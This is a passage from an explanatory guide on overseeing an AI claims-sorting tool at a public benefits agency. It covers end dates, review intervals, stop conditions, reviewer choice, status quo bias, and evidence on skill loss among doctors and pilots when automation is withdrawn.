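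Renewal isn't inevitable, though. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament expired, contrary to what scholars commonly assume. But some may have expired because they had done their job, and in those cases the end date made little difference. Temporary laws also grew from 3.5% of legislation in the first parliament to 15.4% in the nineteenth. He found that parliament's use of them had little to do with experimenting and improving regulation, the purposes scholars usually give for them.

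Even a real deadline achieves little if the review tied to it is poor. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* reaches this conclusion about COVID-19 emergency laws, many of which had end dates.

End dates also create uncertainty, which makes planning harder. The US Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times, sometimes after it had already lapsed, before making it permanent in 2015. Until then, companies had to plan long research projects without knowing whether the credit would still exist. At the benefits agency, a supplier might charge more for a one-year permission than for a five-year one, and caseworkers might not bother to learn a tool that could be gone by spring. The director can reduce these problems by setting a date late enough to make the tool worth adopting and by publishing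 the renewal criteria in advance.

The date of the renewal decision matters as much as the end date. If returning to manual sorting would take four months and the agency decides only two weeks before permission lapses, it would have to renew or leave claims unsorted. The director should schedule the decision early enough to allow a full withdrawal before the end date. If nobody has renewed the permission by the decision date, the agency should start to withdraw.

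### How often to review

An end date two years away may be reasonable for the contract but too distant for technology that can change substantially within months. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure for February was under 1%.

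IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. The exact share is open to doubt because Anthropic's own model did the rating, but even a much smaller rise would be a large change for six months.

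An organisation that reviewed its AI use every February would have recorded under 1% in 2026 and not checked again until February 2027. By then, people might have spent half a year or more reorganising their work around the change. An AI company will change faster than a benefits agency, but the agency may be buying the same models from its supplier.

A rough calculation can help the director choose an interval. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *m* the number of harmful changes the agency expects in a year, and *h* the yearly harm from a change that nobody notices. If reviews are *T* years apart, a change goes unnoticed for *T*/2 years on average, so

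yearly cost = *c*/*T* + *mhT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*mh*). Suppose a review costs $25,000, a harmful change happens once every two years, and an unnoticed one does $1.6 million of harm a year. The best interval is three months, at a yearly cost of $200,000. Annual reviews would cost $425,000, almost all of it from harm that continued unnoticed between reviews. If harmful changes became four times as frequent, the agency should review twice as often.

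The calculation assumes that changes arrive at random, but the agency can anticipate many of them. The director can require an extra review whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model, another system starts to use the tool's output, or the tool gains the power to make a new kind of decision.

The monthly audit wouldn't catch a change like the one at Anthropic, because it only counts errors. The tool's error rate could stay at 2% while the share of claims that no caseworker opens rose from 1% to 26%. The agency would then depend on the tool far more than the director had agreed to. She needs a second stop condition, such as pausing any expansion once caseworkers leave more than 5% of claims unopened. The case-management software probably records who opened each claim, so the agency could check this every week with almost no extra work.

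### When the promise itself gives way

An organisation can write a clear stop condition and still abandon it. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

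The company removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on regular risk reports and their outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

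Anthropic's main reason was that one developer pausing while others continued could do harm, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

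Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider this a broken commitment. Some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans.

The company's argument has some force, because if a rival would soon build the same system with weaker safeguards, a pause by one developer might protect nobody. Anthropic also made the change openly, in a published policy with numbered versions, so outsiders could see what it had removed. But it had competitors in 2023 too, and could foresee that a pause would let them get ahead. It could have written an exception for this case into the first version, so that readers knew how far they could rely on the promise.

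The director can foresee the reasons people will give her for carrying on after a breach. They will say that the next version fixes the problem, that other agencies still use the tool, or that the backlog is too long to stop now. She can list these reasons in the approval and state which, if any, would justify carrying on. If she would accept a long backlog as a reason, she should say how long it must be.

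Organisations can also weaken a condition without dropping it. Suppose the tool's error rate is 4%, and somebody proposes to count only payments more than a week late. If half the late payments are less than a week late, the measured rate falls to 2%, and the monthly chance of an alarm drops from 85% to under 5%. Halving the sample to 250 claims while keeping the threshold at 16 errors has almost the same effect on that chance. Either change could look like a sensible administrative adjustment in meeting minutes, and the threshold in the approval document would still be 16.

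### Who must agree to a change

Anthropic wrote its own commitment and was free to remove it. If the director can do the same with her stop conditions, they bind her only as long as she wants them to. Someone else should have to agree before she loosens one, preferably a person or committee that doesn't report to her and whose budget doesn't depend on the tool's savings. The agency's audit committee might be suitable. She should also need consent to change the definition of an error, the sample or the deadline for acting, not just the threshold.

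The director could tighten a condition on her own, since stricter conditions don't require the same protection. A looser condition should apply only to later months. If the auditors have already found 16 errors, the head of claims must still act on them, even if the committee decides the next day that the trigger should have been 20.

Making the thresholds too hard to change has a drawback, because the director sets them before deployment, when she knows least about how the tool will behave. Three months of audits might show that caseworkers cause late payments in 3% of the claims they sort by hand, in which case a 2% limit for the tool makes little sense. She can plan for this by scheduling one recalibration after the third month, using the error rate of manual sorting as the benchmark. The old limit stays in force until the committee agrees to a new one.

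## Running the review

On the decision date, someone has to review the results and decide whether the agency keeps the sorting tool. The director knows the tool best, but she also approved it, and the experiments on responsibility suggest that having approved it will make her somewhat slower to give it up. We can see whether something similar happens in working organisations by looking at banks, where managers who approved a loan must later decide whether to admit that it has gone bad.

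### New managers and old loans

In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years. A bank recognises a bad loan in two stages. It first sets money aside for the expected loss (a provision), and later writes the loan off, accepting that the borrower won't repay. Staw and colleagues predicted that banks would become less committed to problem loans when senior managers left. Consistent with this, turnover among senior managers predicted both provisions and write-offs.

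The researchers also checked whether bad loans had cost the managers their jobs, and found that provisions and write-offs didn't predict who left. But a board that had begun to worry about its loans might have both replaced the managers and demanded larger provisions. Provisions would then have risen after the change even if the new managers judged the loans exactly as their predecessors had.

Ideally, researchers would replace managers at random. But real departures are far from random, as Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019) explain in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*. Chief executives tend to leave when their company, their industry or the whole economy is doing badly, and a retirement described as voluntary may actually be a dismissal. Departures at India's government-owned banks are closer to random, because chief executives there must retire at 60 however well the bank is doing.

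*The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis* (Tantri, 2025) used this rule to study the global financial crisis. Eleven of the 27 banks got a new chief executive during the crisis because the old one had reached retirement age. At the time, the central bank was letting banks ease the terms of struggling borrowers' loans without recording a loss. In any given quarter, banks with a new chief executive were 28.9% less likely than the others to lend to a financially weak company, a gap of only 1.1 percentage points. They were also 29.6% less likely to ease a weak company's terms.

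Two findings are evidence against the possibility that the old chief executives knew something about these companies that justified helping them. When the central bank ended its leniency in 2015 and sent in auditors, banks that had kept their old chief executive fell further short of the provisions the auditors required. Companies that borrowed from banks with new chief executives also later increased their investment faster.

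Tantri attributes the difference to career incentives rather than a need to justify past choices. A chief executive's next job depends on the profits he reports, so one near the end of his term gains by delaying a loss. A new one has less reason to delay, because he will probably still be in charge when the loan fails. In normal times, outgoing and new chief executives treated weak borrowers much the same. New ones also delayed losses if their bank was so short of capital that admitting the losses could threaten its survival.

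For the benefits agency, this means a new reviewer helps only if her interests differ from the director's. A finance chief who has already spent the tool's expected savings would be a poor choice, even if she had no part in the approval. Someone close to the supplier's staff might also be a poor choice, since Doering (2018) notes that research on escalation gives reason to expect trouble when lenders have personal ties to their clients. If the agency can no longer sort claims by hand, almost any reviewer will find reasons to keep the tool.

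### What a newcomer may get wrong

A new manager can also stop things that were going well. Sarkar and colleagues examined 79 retirements at Indian government-owned banks from 2002 onwards. In the new chief executive's first quarter, provisions rose by 8.5% relative to the bank's income, and over the transition year loan volume fell by 7.04%.

Some of this was honest and useful, because the extra provisions did anticipate later bad loans. But the fall in lending didn't come from cutting off borrowers whom the old chief executive had been propping up. The bank's shares also fell by 1.7% more than expected around the date when a new chief executive announced results, whereas investors usually welcome the truth about losses. The researchers conclude that newcomers were protecting themselves from blame for risks they didn't yet understand. They found no such changes at government-owned companies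 outside banking, where a newcomer can more easily see what she has inherited.

Losing experienced people can also do harm. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025) found that high staff turnover made banks worse at producing information and increased their risk, especially when it reduced the staff's experience and expertise. An AI tool is probably at least as hard for a newcomer to understand as a portfolio of loans. A newcomer won't know, for example, that January's errors came from a faulty form, or that caseworkers have good reason to ignore one of the tool's warnings.

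The pilot calculation's invented figures can show how much this matters. As before, 70% of tools are good. With an exit cost of $12 million, keeping a bad tool costs $13 million more than withdrawing it. Suppose a good tool still has $18 million of gains to come at the time of the review. Wrongly withdrawing it then costs $30 million, because the agency loses those gains and pays the exit cost.

| Reviewer | Keeps a bad tool | Withdraws a good tool | Average cost of mistakes |
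|---|---|---|---|
| The director | 50% of the time | 2% of the time | $2.37 million |
| A newcomer working alone | 20% | 15% | $3.93 million |
| A newcomer who hears the director's evidence | 20% | 5% | $1.83 million |

The newcomer is much better at spotting bad tools, but she does more damage than the director when she decides alone. She is the better choice only if she withdraws fewer than about 7.6% of good tools. The agency can get most of the benefit of both people if the director gives evidence and answers questions while someone else decides. The audit committee might pick the head of another benefits programme and give her two experienced caseworkers as advisers. It should tell her that withdrawing a good tool will count against her as much as keeping a bad one. Otherwise, she may protect herself as the new bank chiefs did.

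Even then, some bias will probably remain, as it did when new decision-makers took over in the experiments with senior executives and failing products.

### Outside auditors

An agency can also bring in an outside reviewer, as the largest AI developers have promised to do. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord they signed with President Trump in September includes independent audits. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed in early December to hire, by the end of 2026, an external auditor "to monitor model safety". They will also aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors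 to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

These arrangements are too new to show whether outside review changes decisions. The audit of India's banks gives a better idea of what makes an outside reviewer effective. The central bank chose the auditors, who could see how a borrower was doing with other lenders. The auditors could instruct a bank to set aside more money, and the bank had to publish any shortfall larger than 15% of its own provisions. An auditor hired by the company it reviews, with no deadline for reporting, starts from a weaker position.

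Secrecy can weaken outside review further. In August 2026, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). An agency buying a model that had passed such a check couldn't tell what the model had to do to pass.

Even a thorough audit of the supplier's model wouldn't show whether the sorting tool delays the wrong claims in the director's own agency. If she wants an outsider to review that, the audit committee should appoint the reviewer, give him the claims records instead of the supplier's summary, and require a published report several weeks before the decision date.

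### Two ways to ask

The committee that receives the evidence could ask either "Is there reason to stop?" or "Would we approve this today, knowing what we know?" Suppose it estimates that keeping the tool for another year would leave the agency somewhere between $2 million worse off and $3 million better off than withdrawing it. The committee would carry on if it asked the first question, because it would find no proof of harm, but it would stop if it asked the second, because it would find no proof of benefit.

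The first question is also weak because an agency that measures little will find little reason to stop using the tool. To answer the second, somebody has to describe what the committee would be approving, which after two years may differ a good deal from what the director approved. But like asking whether she would buy the tool today, the second question understates the case for keeping a tool already in place.

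A better version is "Given the tool, contract and staff we have today, will the agency do better next year if it keeps the tool, restricts it or withdraws it?" This compares the options on equal terms, so the committee can give weight to the middle of the range, which favours keeping the tool by $0.5 million. This wording is preferable because it matches the test for escalation, though that is a logical argument and not an experimental result.

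### The reversal test

Even when the question is fair, people can favour whatever level of AI use they have now. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

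The two philosophers devised their test for arguments about enhancing human intelligence, but it works for any quantity that can go up or down by degrees. It has four steps:

1. Take a proposed change that people reject because they think it would make things worse overall.
2. Ask them about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If they reject that too, ask them why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
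4. If they can't give a good reason, suspect status quo bias.

A quantity can take many values, and few of them are better than both slightly higher and slightly lower ones. It would be a coincidence if the agency had landed on one of those few. People who defend the present level therefore have to explain why it is right, although the test doesn't prove that it is wrong.

Suppose the agency now lets the tool award 20% of claims without a caseworker. Someone proposes cutting this to 10%, and the head of claims objects that people would wait longer for their money. The reviewer asks her whether she would raise it to 30%. If she refuses because there would be more mistakes, she has to explain why 20% is the right level. It isn't enough that the supplier set it there. A good reason would be that these are the claims where an employer has confirmed the applicant's wages, and that mistakes become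 much more common beyond them.

The same test can expose a bias against AI. A union representative might oppose raising the share to 30% because he thinks claimants would suffer. If he also wouldn't cut the share to 10%, he should give the committee the same kind of explanation as the head of claims.

Both of them could have sound reasons to leave the share alone. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burden of making a change can outweigh its benefits. In their example, the United States might reasonably keep its units of measurement even though the metric system is better. Risk can also justify leaving things as they are, but only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. The test is less informative about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a good stopping point.

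The reversal test doesn't work at the end of a scale. If the tool awards no claims by itself, nobody can propose that it award fewer. The reviewer can instead apply Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* to something the tool affects, such as waiting time. Suppose claimants wait four weeks for a first payment. Letting the tool award simple claims would reduce this to three weeks, but the committee thinks the change would do more harm than good. It also doesn't want the wait to rise to five weeks.

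The reviewer asks the committee to imagine that a recession is about to increase the wait from four weeks to five, and that using the tool would keep it at four. If members would use the tool then, he asks them to imagine that the recession ends and the wait falls to three weeks with the tool still awarding claims. He then asks whether they would stop the tool from awarding claims, which would return the wait to four weeks. If they wouldn't, they have a strong reason to let it award simple claims now, without a recession.

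With AI, though, the committee might also refuse to take the authority away because withdrawal has become expensive, for example if the agency moved its claims staff to other work during the recession. Bostrom and Ord thought that people getting used to an enhancement was unlikely to matter much in their example, but an agency's growing dependence on a tool could matter a great deal. Members should therefore answer the last question as if withdrawal cost nothing, and count the cost of withdrawal separately.

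### When renewing feels like taking action

Research on defaults supports setting an end date, because a tool that needs renewal can't continue just because nobody thought about it. But Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, found that requiring action to continue can make people more willing to continue when they do consider the decision.

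In all four experiments, participants imagined running a six-year, $10 million project to hide aircraft from radar. After they had spent three years and $5 million, another firm launched a better product. For some participants, the project would close unless they authorised more money. For others, the company had already set aside the whole budget, and the project would continue unless they stopped it. Everyone then rated their willingness to proceed from 0 to 100.

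| Participants | Continuing was the action | Stopping was the action | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 students in Hong Kong | 57.2 | 39.8 | 0.62 |
| 166 Americans online | 53.5 | 45.0 | 0.27 |
| 299 Americans online | 49.5 | 38.9 | 0.31 |
| 229 students in Hong Kong | 54.3 | 44.0 | 0.41 |

Taken alone, the second result could be due to chance. The experiments combined showed a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.21 to 0.53. The last two experiments also included a third group, whose instructions didn't make clear which option required action. Most people in this group assumed that they would have to act to stop the project.

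Feldman and Wong attribute the difference to a feeling that people should act after bad results. They cite an earlier study in which two football coaches each lose a match, one after changing his team and the other after leaving it unchanged. Most people (78%) thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret. When both coaches had also lost the previous match, only 31% thought so. If renewal is the only action available after a bad year, renewing may feel like doing something about the problem.

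The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because everyone in these experiments had to make a decision, while an end date mainly helps when nobody would otherwise make one. The hypothetical inattentive and attached agencies, which each had a 5% yearly chance of dropping a tool, illustrate this difference.

Suppose an annual end date makes both agencies decide every year, and framing renewal as the action raises people's willingness to continue by 0.37 standard deviations. If willingness follows a bell curve, the chance of withdrawal at each review falls from 50% to about 36% at the inattentive agency, and from 5% to about 2% at the attached one.

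| Chance that the tool is still in use after five years | Inattentive agency | Attached agency |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | 77% | 77% |
| Annual end date, wording has no effect | 3% | 77% |
| Annual end date, renewal framed as the action | 11% | 89% |

The inattentive agency should clearly have an end date despite the framing effect. The attached agency could keep more bad tools unless it rewords the choice. These figures are rough because Feldman and Wong measured individuals' ratings of one imaginary project, not committee votes. They also call for tests in real situations.

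The agency can keep the end date in its rules and still give the committee two actions to choose between. If permission lapses on 30 June, the decision paper might read:

> The committee will issue one of two orders today. Under Order A, the head of claims will keep the tool in use until 30 June next year, continue the monthly audit, and keep six people sorting claims by hand. Under Order B, the head of claims will withdraw the tool by 30 June this year, return doubtful claims to manual sorting from Monday, and report the backlog every week.

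Both orders require a named person to act, so a member who feels that something must change can choose either. The paper could include a third order that restricts the tool to simple claims. If the committee issues no order, the agency starts to withdraw the tool, as the approval requires. Feldman and Wong didn't test a version in which both options were actions, so this wording is an inference from their results.

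### An agenda for the meeting

The review needs five items, and the evidence for them varies.

| Item | What the committee does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Compares each audit result with its stop condition, and counts missing data as a breach | Experiments: minimum targets reduced further investment, and rules that people hadn't written themselves worked better |
| Exit costs | Updates the checklist for withdrawal and for a change of supplier | Judgement: the costs belong in the decision, but no experiment tested the checklist |
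| Objections and harm | Hears from people who opposed the tool and people it affected | Judgement, helped by case studies of cancelled systems |
| Written decision | Issues one order, with reasons and any dissent | Mixed experiments on making people account for how they decided |
| Next end date | Sets the date and the decision date before it | Studies of defaults and state policies support having a date; its length is a judgement |

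The papers for the first item should leave out what the agency paid for the tool. The experiments on other people's sunk costs support this precaution. Members could also write down which order they favour before the director speaks, so that her view doesn't settle the matter early, though this suggestion rests on judgement.

For the second item, the head of claims should report what has changed since the last estimate, such as how many of the original claims sorters still work at the agency. Even if the committee is sure to renew, it needs to know whether exit has become more expensive, because it may want to pay for more fallback capacity.

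The third item takes the most preparation. The reviewer should find the people who objected when the director approved the tool, look up what they predicted, and check whether it happened. An objector may have been right that the tool would miss handwritten forms but wrong about everything else. The reviewer should also interview a random sample of claimants whose cases the tool delayed, because complaints alone would leave out people who gave up or never knew that software had sorted their claim. Caseworkers may speak more freely to someone who doesn't manage them.

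The written decision should state what result would have led the committee to choose the other order. If members can't name one, they probably haven't weighed the evidence, and the audit committee can send the decision back.

The committee should set the next end date before the meeting ends, while the results are in front of it. A tool that came close to breaching a stop condition might get six months, and one that has a clean record and would be easy to stop using might get two years. If members disagree about whether to renew at all, they should compromise on a short renewal only if they can name the evidence that will arrive before it ends.

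## Keeping withdrawal possible after deployment

If the committee orders the head of claims to withdraw the tool by 30 June, she will need enough people who can still sort claims by hand. Their number falls while the tool works well, because nobody needs them to do it.

The ability to withdraw the tool shrinks in several ways. If the agency moves its claims sorters to other jobs and a fifth of those remaining resign each year, about half will be left after three years. Those who stay get out of practice. The manual procedure goes out of date because staff enter each change in the benefit rules into the tool's settings but don't update the old checklist. Other systems also come to depend on the tool. For example, the finance team might build a forecast on its daily count of doubtful claims without telling the head of claims.

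An agency can count departed staff, outdated documents and software connections. Skill loss is harder to notice, and most of the research on it comes from medicine and aviation.

### Doctors who searched for growths with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

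The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. AI exposure still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

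Nobody assigned centres or doctors at random to start using AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

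Another result from the study gives some support to these doubts. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become worse at searching and the AI made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń's team called the study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

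A June 2026 follow-up from Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

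| Source | Doctors | When the doctors worked without AI | Detection before AI | Detection later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On days between AI days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the AI had gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After the AI had gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The rise among the less experienced doctors disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a modest loss of skill is still possible.

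Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is withdrawn. If so, an agency that withdraws a tool should expect its staff to do worse at first and then recover. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), a three-year Japanese study of 4,712 colonoscopies, found that detection without AI didn't decline, although the doctors' three extra years of experience could have hidden some loss.

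### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even though only two ever practised with all the automation off.

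The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, 15 of the 16 could tune the older radio equipment and 15 could reach the first beacon. But seven missed a later point on the route by three nautical miles or more, or flew well to one side of it, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. When the experimenters secretly made an altimeter lag, all 16 said something was wrong, yet 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

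Casner and colleagues didn't test these pilots before they began using automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. But the pattern they found matches the results of a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of where they were.

Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Recent practice was a better predictor of their performance than total flying experience or time since flight school. Pilots may also not notice that their skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but flew all five basic manoeuvres below the standard for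 a US airline pilot's certificate.

Sorting claims is mostly thinking, so the navigation results are probably the better guide. A caseworker who hasn't sorted a claim for a year will still know how to open the file and fill in the form, but she may have forgotten which combinations of dates and employers are suspicious. The head of claims shouldn't rely on asking her whether she could still do the job.

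### How fast a backlog grows

The number of people left matters at least as much as their skill. Suppose an agency much larger than the director's handles 10,000 cases a day. One worker can sort 50, so it once employed 200 sorters. It has kept 20 of them, and it would need 90 working days to hire and train the rest. If *k* is the number of sorters it has kept and *D* the number of days it needs to rebuild, then

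backlog = *D* × (10,000 − 50*k*)

With 20 sorters, the agency falls behind by 9,000 cases a day, and the backlog reaches 810,000 after 90 days. With 60, it falls behind by 7,000 a day and the backlog reaches 630,000. Both figures assume all the new sorters start on the last day. If they arrive steadily over the 90 days, both backlogs are about half as large.

The backlog doesn't shrink when the agency is back to 200 sorters, because they can only keep up with new cases. Another 50 people would need 324 working days to clear 810,000 cases. Lost skill matters most at this stage. If the 200 sorters on the rebuilt team each handle 40 cases a day instead of 50, the backlog grows by 2,000 cases a day.

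Keeping 40 more sorters at $80,000 each costs $3.2 million a year. If the agency has to withdraw the tool suddenly, the extra sorters make the backlog 180,000 cases smaller. At $100 of harm per delayed case, that prevents $18 million of harm. Unless their ordinary work is also useful, the extra staff are therefore worth their pay only if the chance of a sudden withdrawal is more than about 18% a year.

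The agency could do better by rebuilding faster. Cutting the rebuilding time from 90 days to 70 reduces the backlog as much as keeping the 40 extra sorters. Suppose 80 former sorters now work elsewhere in the agency, spend one day a month sorting cases, and can return full-time within ten working days. Their practice takes 960 working days a year, equivalent to about four full-time jobs.

| Arrangement | Extra cost a year | Backlog after 90 working days |
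|---|---|---|
| 20 sorters | None | 810,000 |
| 60 sorters | $3.2 million | 630,000 |
| 20 sorters and a reserve of 80 | $0.32 million | 490,000 |
| 20 sorters, but only doubtful cases (a fifth of the total) return to people | None | 90,000 |

The reserve costs a tenth as much as the 40 permanent sorters and prevents more of the backlog. While the 80 people in the reserve are sorting cases, their other work goes undone, which costs about $2.1 million in wages over the 80 days. Even so, the reserve is worth having if the chance of a sudden withdrawal is just over 1% a year. This assumes that one day a month is enough practice and that the managers of those 80 will release them, and both assumptions are guesses.

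The last row shows that with 40 sorters, the agency could take back every doubtful case without a backlog, provided that doubtful cases don't take longer than average. But a partial withdrawal like this doesn't help if the tool also fails on simple cases or if the supplier goes out of business.

### Five measures, in order

The director can begin on the day the tool goes live by having people continue to sort a random sample of all claims. If people get only the claims that the tool can't handle, they will lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. A random sample also keeps the auditors' benchmark for manual sorting up to date.

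Practice may not be enough to preserve the skill. The Polish doctors did almost half their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, and their detection rate still fell. In a letter about that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule deliberate practice with the AI off and audit performance with and without AI separately. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, also recommends "AI-off" practice. These are expert opinions, not tested remedies. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The separate audit is therefore the more important recommendation, because it would show the head of claims whether the practice is working.

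Next, the agency should *rehearse switching the tool off*. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes in its review of research on keeping skills that armed forces have a similar problem with tasks soldiers may never perform for real. The large agency's 20 sorters can handle 1,000 cases a day, so the agency could start by taking the tool off a tenth of its cases for a week without creating a backlog. This would measure people's speed and accuracy and show whether the written procedure still works.

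It wouldn't reveal which other systems depend on the tool, because those systems would still receive most of their data. To find them, engineers have to cut off the tool's output completely, first in a test copy of the agency's software and then for a few hours on a quiet day. They should record everything that stops working, including reports that still appear but contain old figures. The altimeter test suggests another exercise, in which the reviewer puts some wrongly sorted claims in the tool's queue and checks whether caseworkers notice the problem and find its cause.

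The agency should also leave rehearsal days out of caseworkers' individual performance figures. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to set off alerts in their airline's data monitoring. Caseworkers will likewise avoid manual sorting if a slow day counts against them.

The third measure is to *keep interfaces and records portable*. The case-management software should accept a queue from any source, including a spreadsheet filled in by hand. For each claim, the agency should store the tool's answer, its stated reason, the model version and what the caseworker did. Without these records, nobody can find the claims a faulty version affected.

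The ordinary rules on records may not require US federal agencies to keep the tool's reasons for delaying a claim. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether something counts as a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, and agencies may destroy some AI-related records as soon as they no longer need them. The tool's reasons might therefore be gone before anyone learns that they were wrong. The director can avoid this by setting a retention period that extends past the appeal deadline.

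The fourth measure is *writing exit terms into the contract*. She should negotiate these before signing if she can, since she has the most bargaining power then. The supplier should agree to keep the service running at the same price for a fixed period after notice, and to export the agency's data in a format other software can read. It should also warn the agency before replacing the model, and let the agency switch off the AI while keeping the rest of the software. The agency should be able to send fewer claims without penalty, so that it doesn't pay the supplier for claims that people are sorting.

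The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on high-impact AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, advises agencies to keep the rights to improvements in their data, such as cleaning and labelling. If caseworkers spend two years correcting an AI tool's answers, those corrections could train a replacement tool or new staff. A companion memorandum requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

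No supplier can promise to return the agency's claims sorters, so the director needs a written agreement with their new managers, and probably with the union, on how quickly they would come back and at what pay. The companies that rehired staff after cutting jobs had to negotiate these terms afterwards.

Finally, when the agency decides to withdraw the tool, it should narrow the tool's scope before ending its use. The head of claims could first halt any expansion, then stop letting the tool award claims by itself, then return doubtful claims to people, and lastly simple ones. At each step she can check the backlog and wait for more sorters before going on. An agency should skip these steps if the tool is doing serious harm, since a slow withdrawal would prolong the harm. The steps also need a final date, or the agency may stop halfway and keep paying for a tool it meant to end.

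### What law and standards require

Several laws and standards now require some of this preparation. Most of them make it easier to change suppliers or to stop a system, but few require anyone to be able to do the work without AI.

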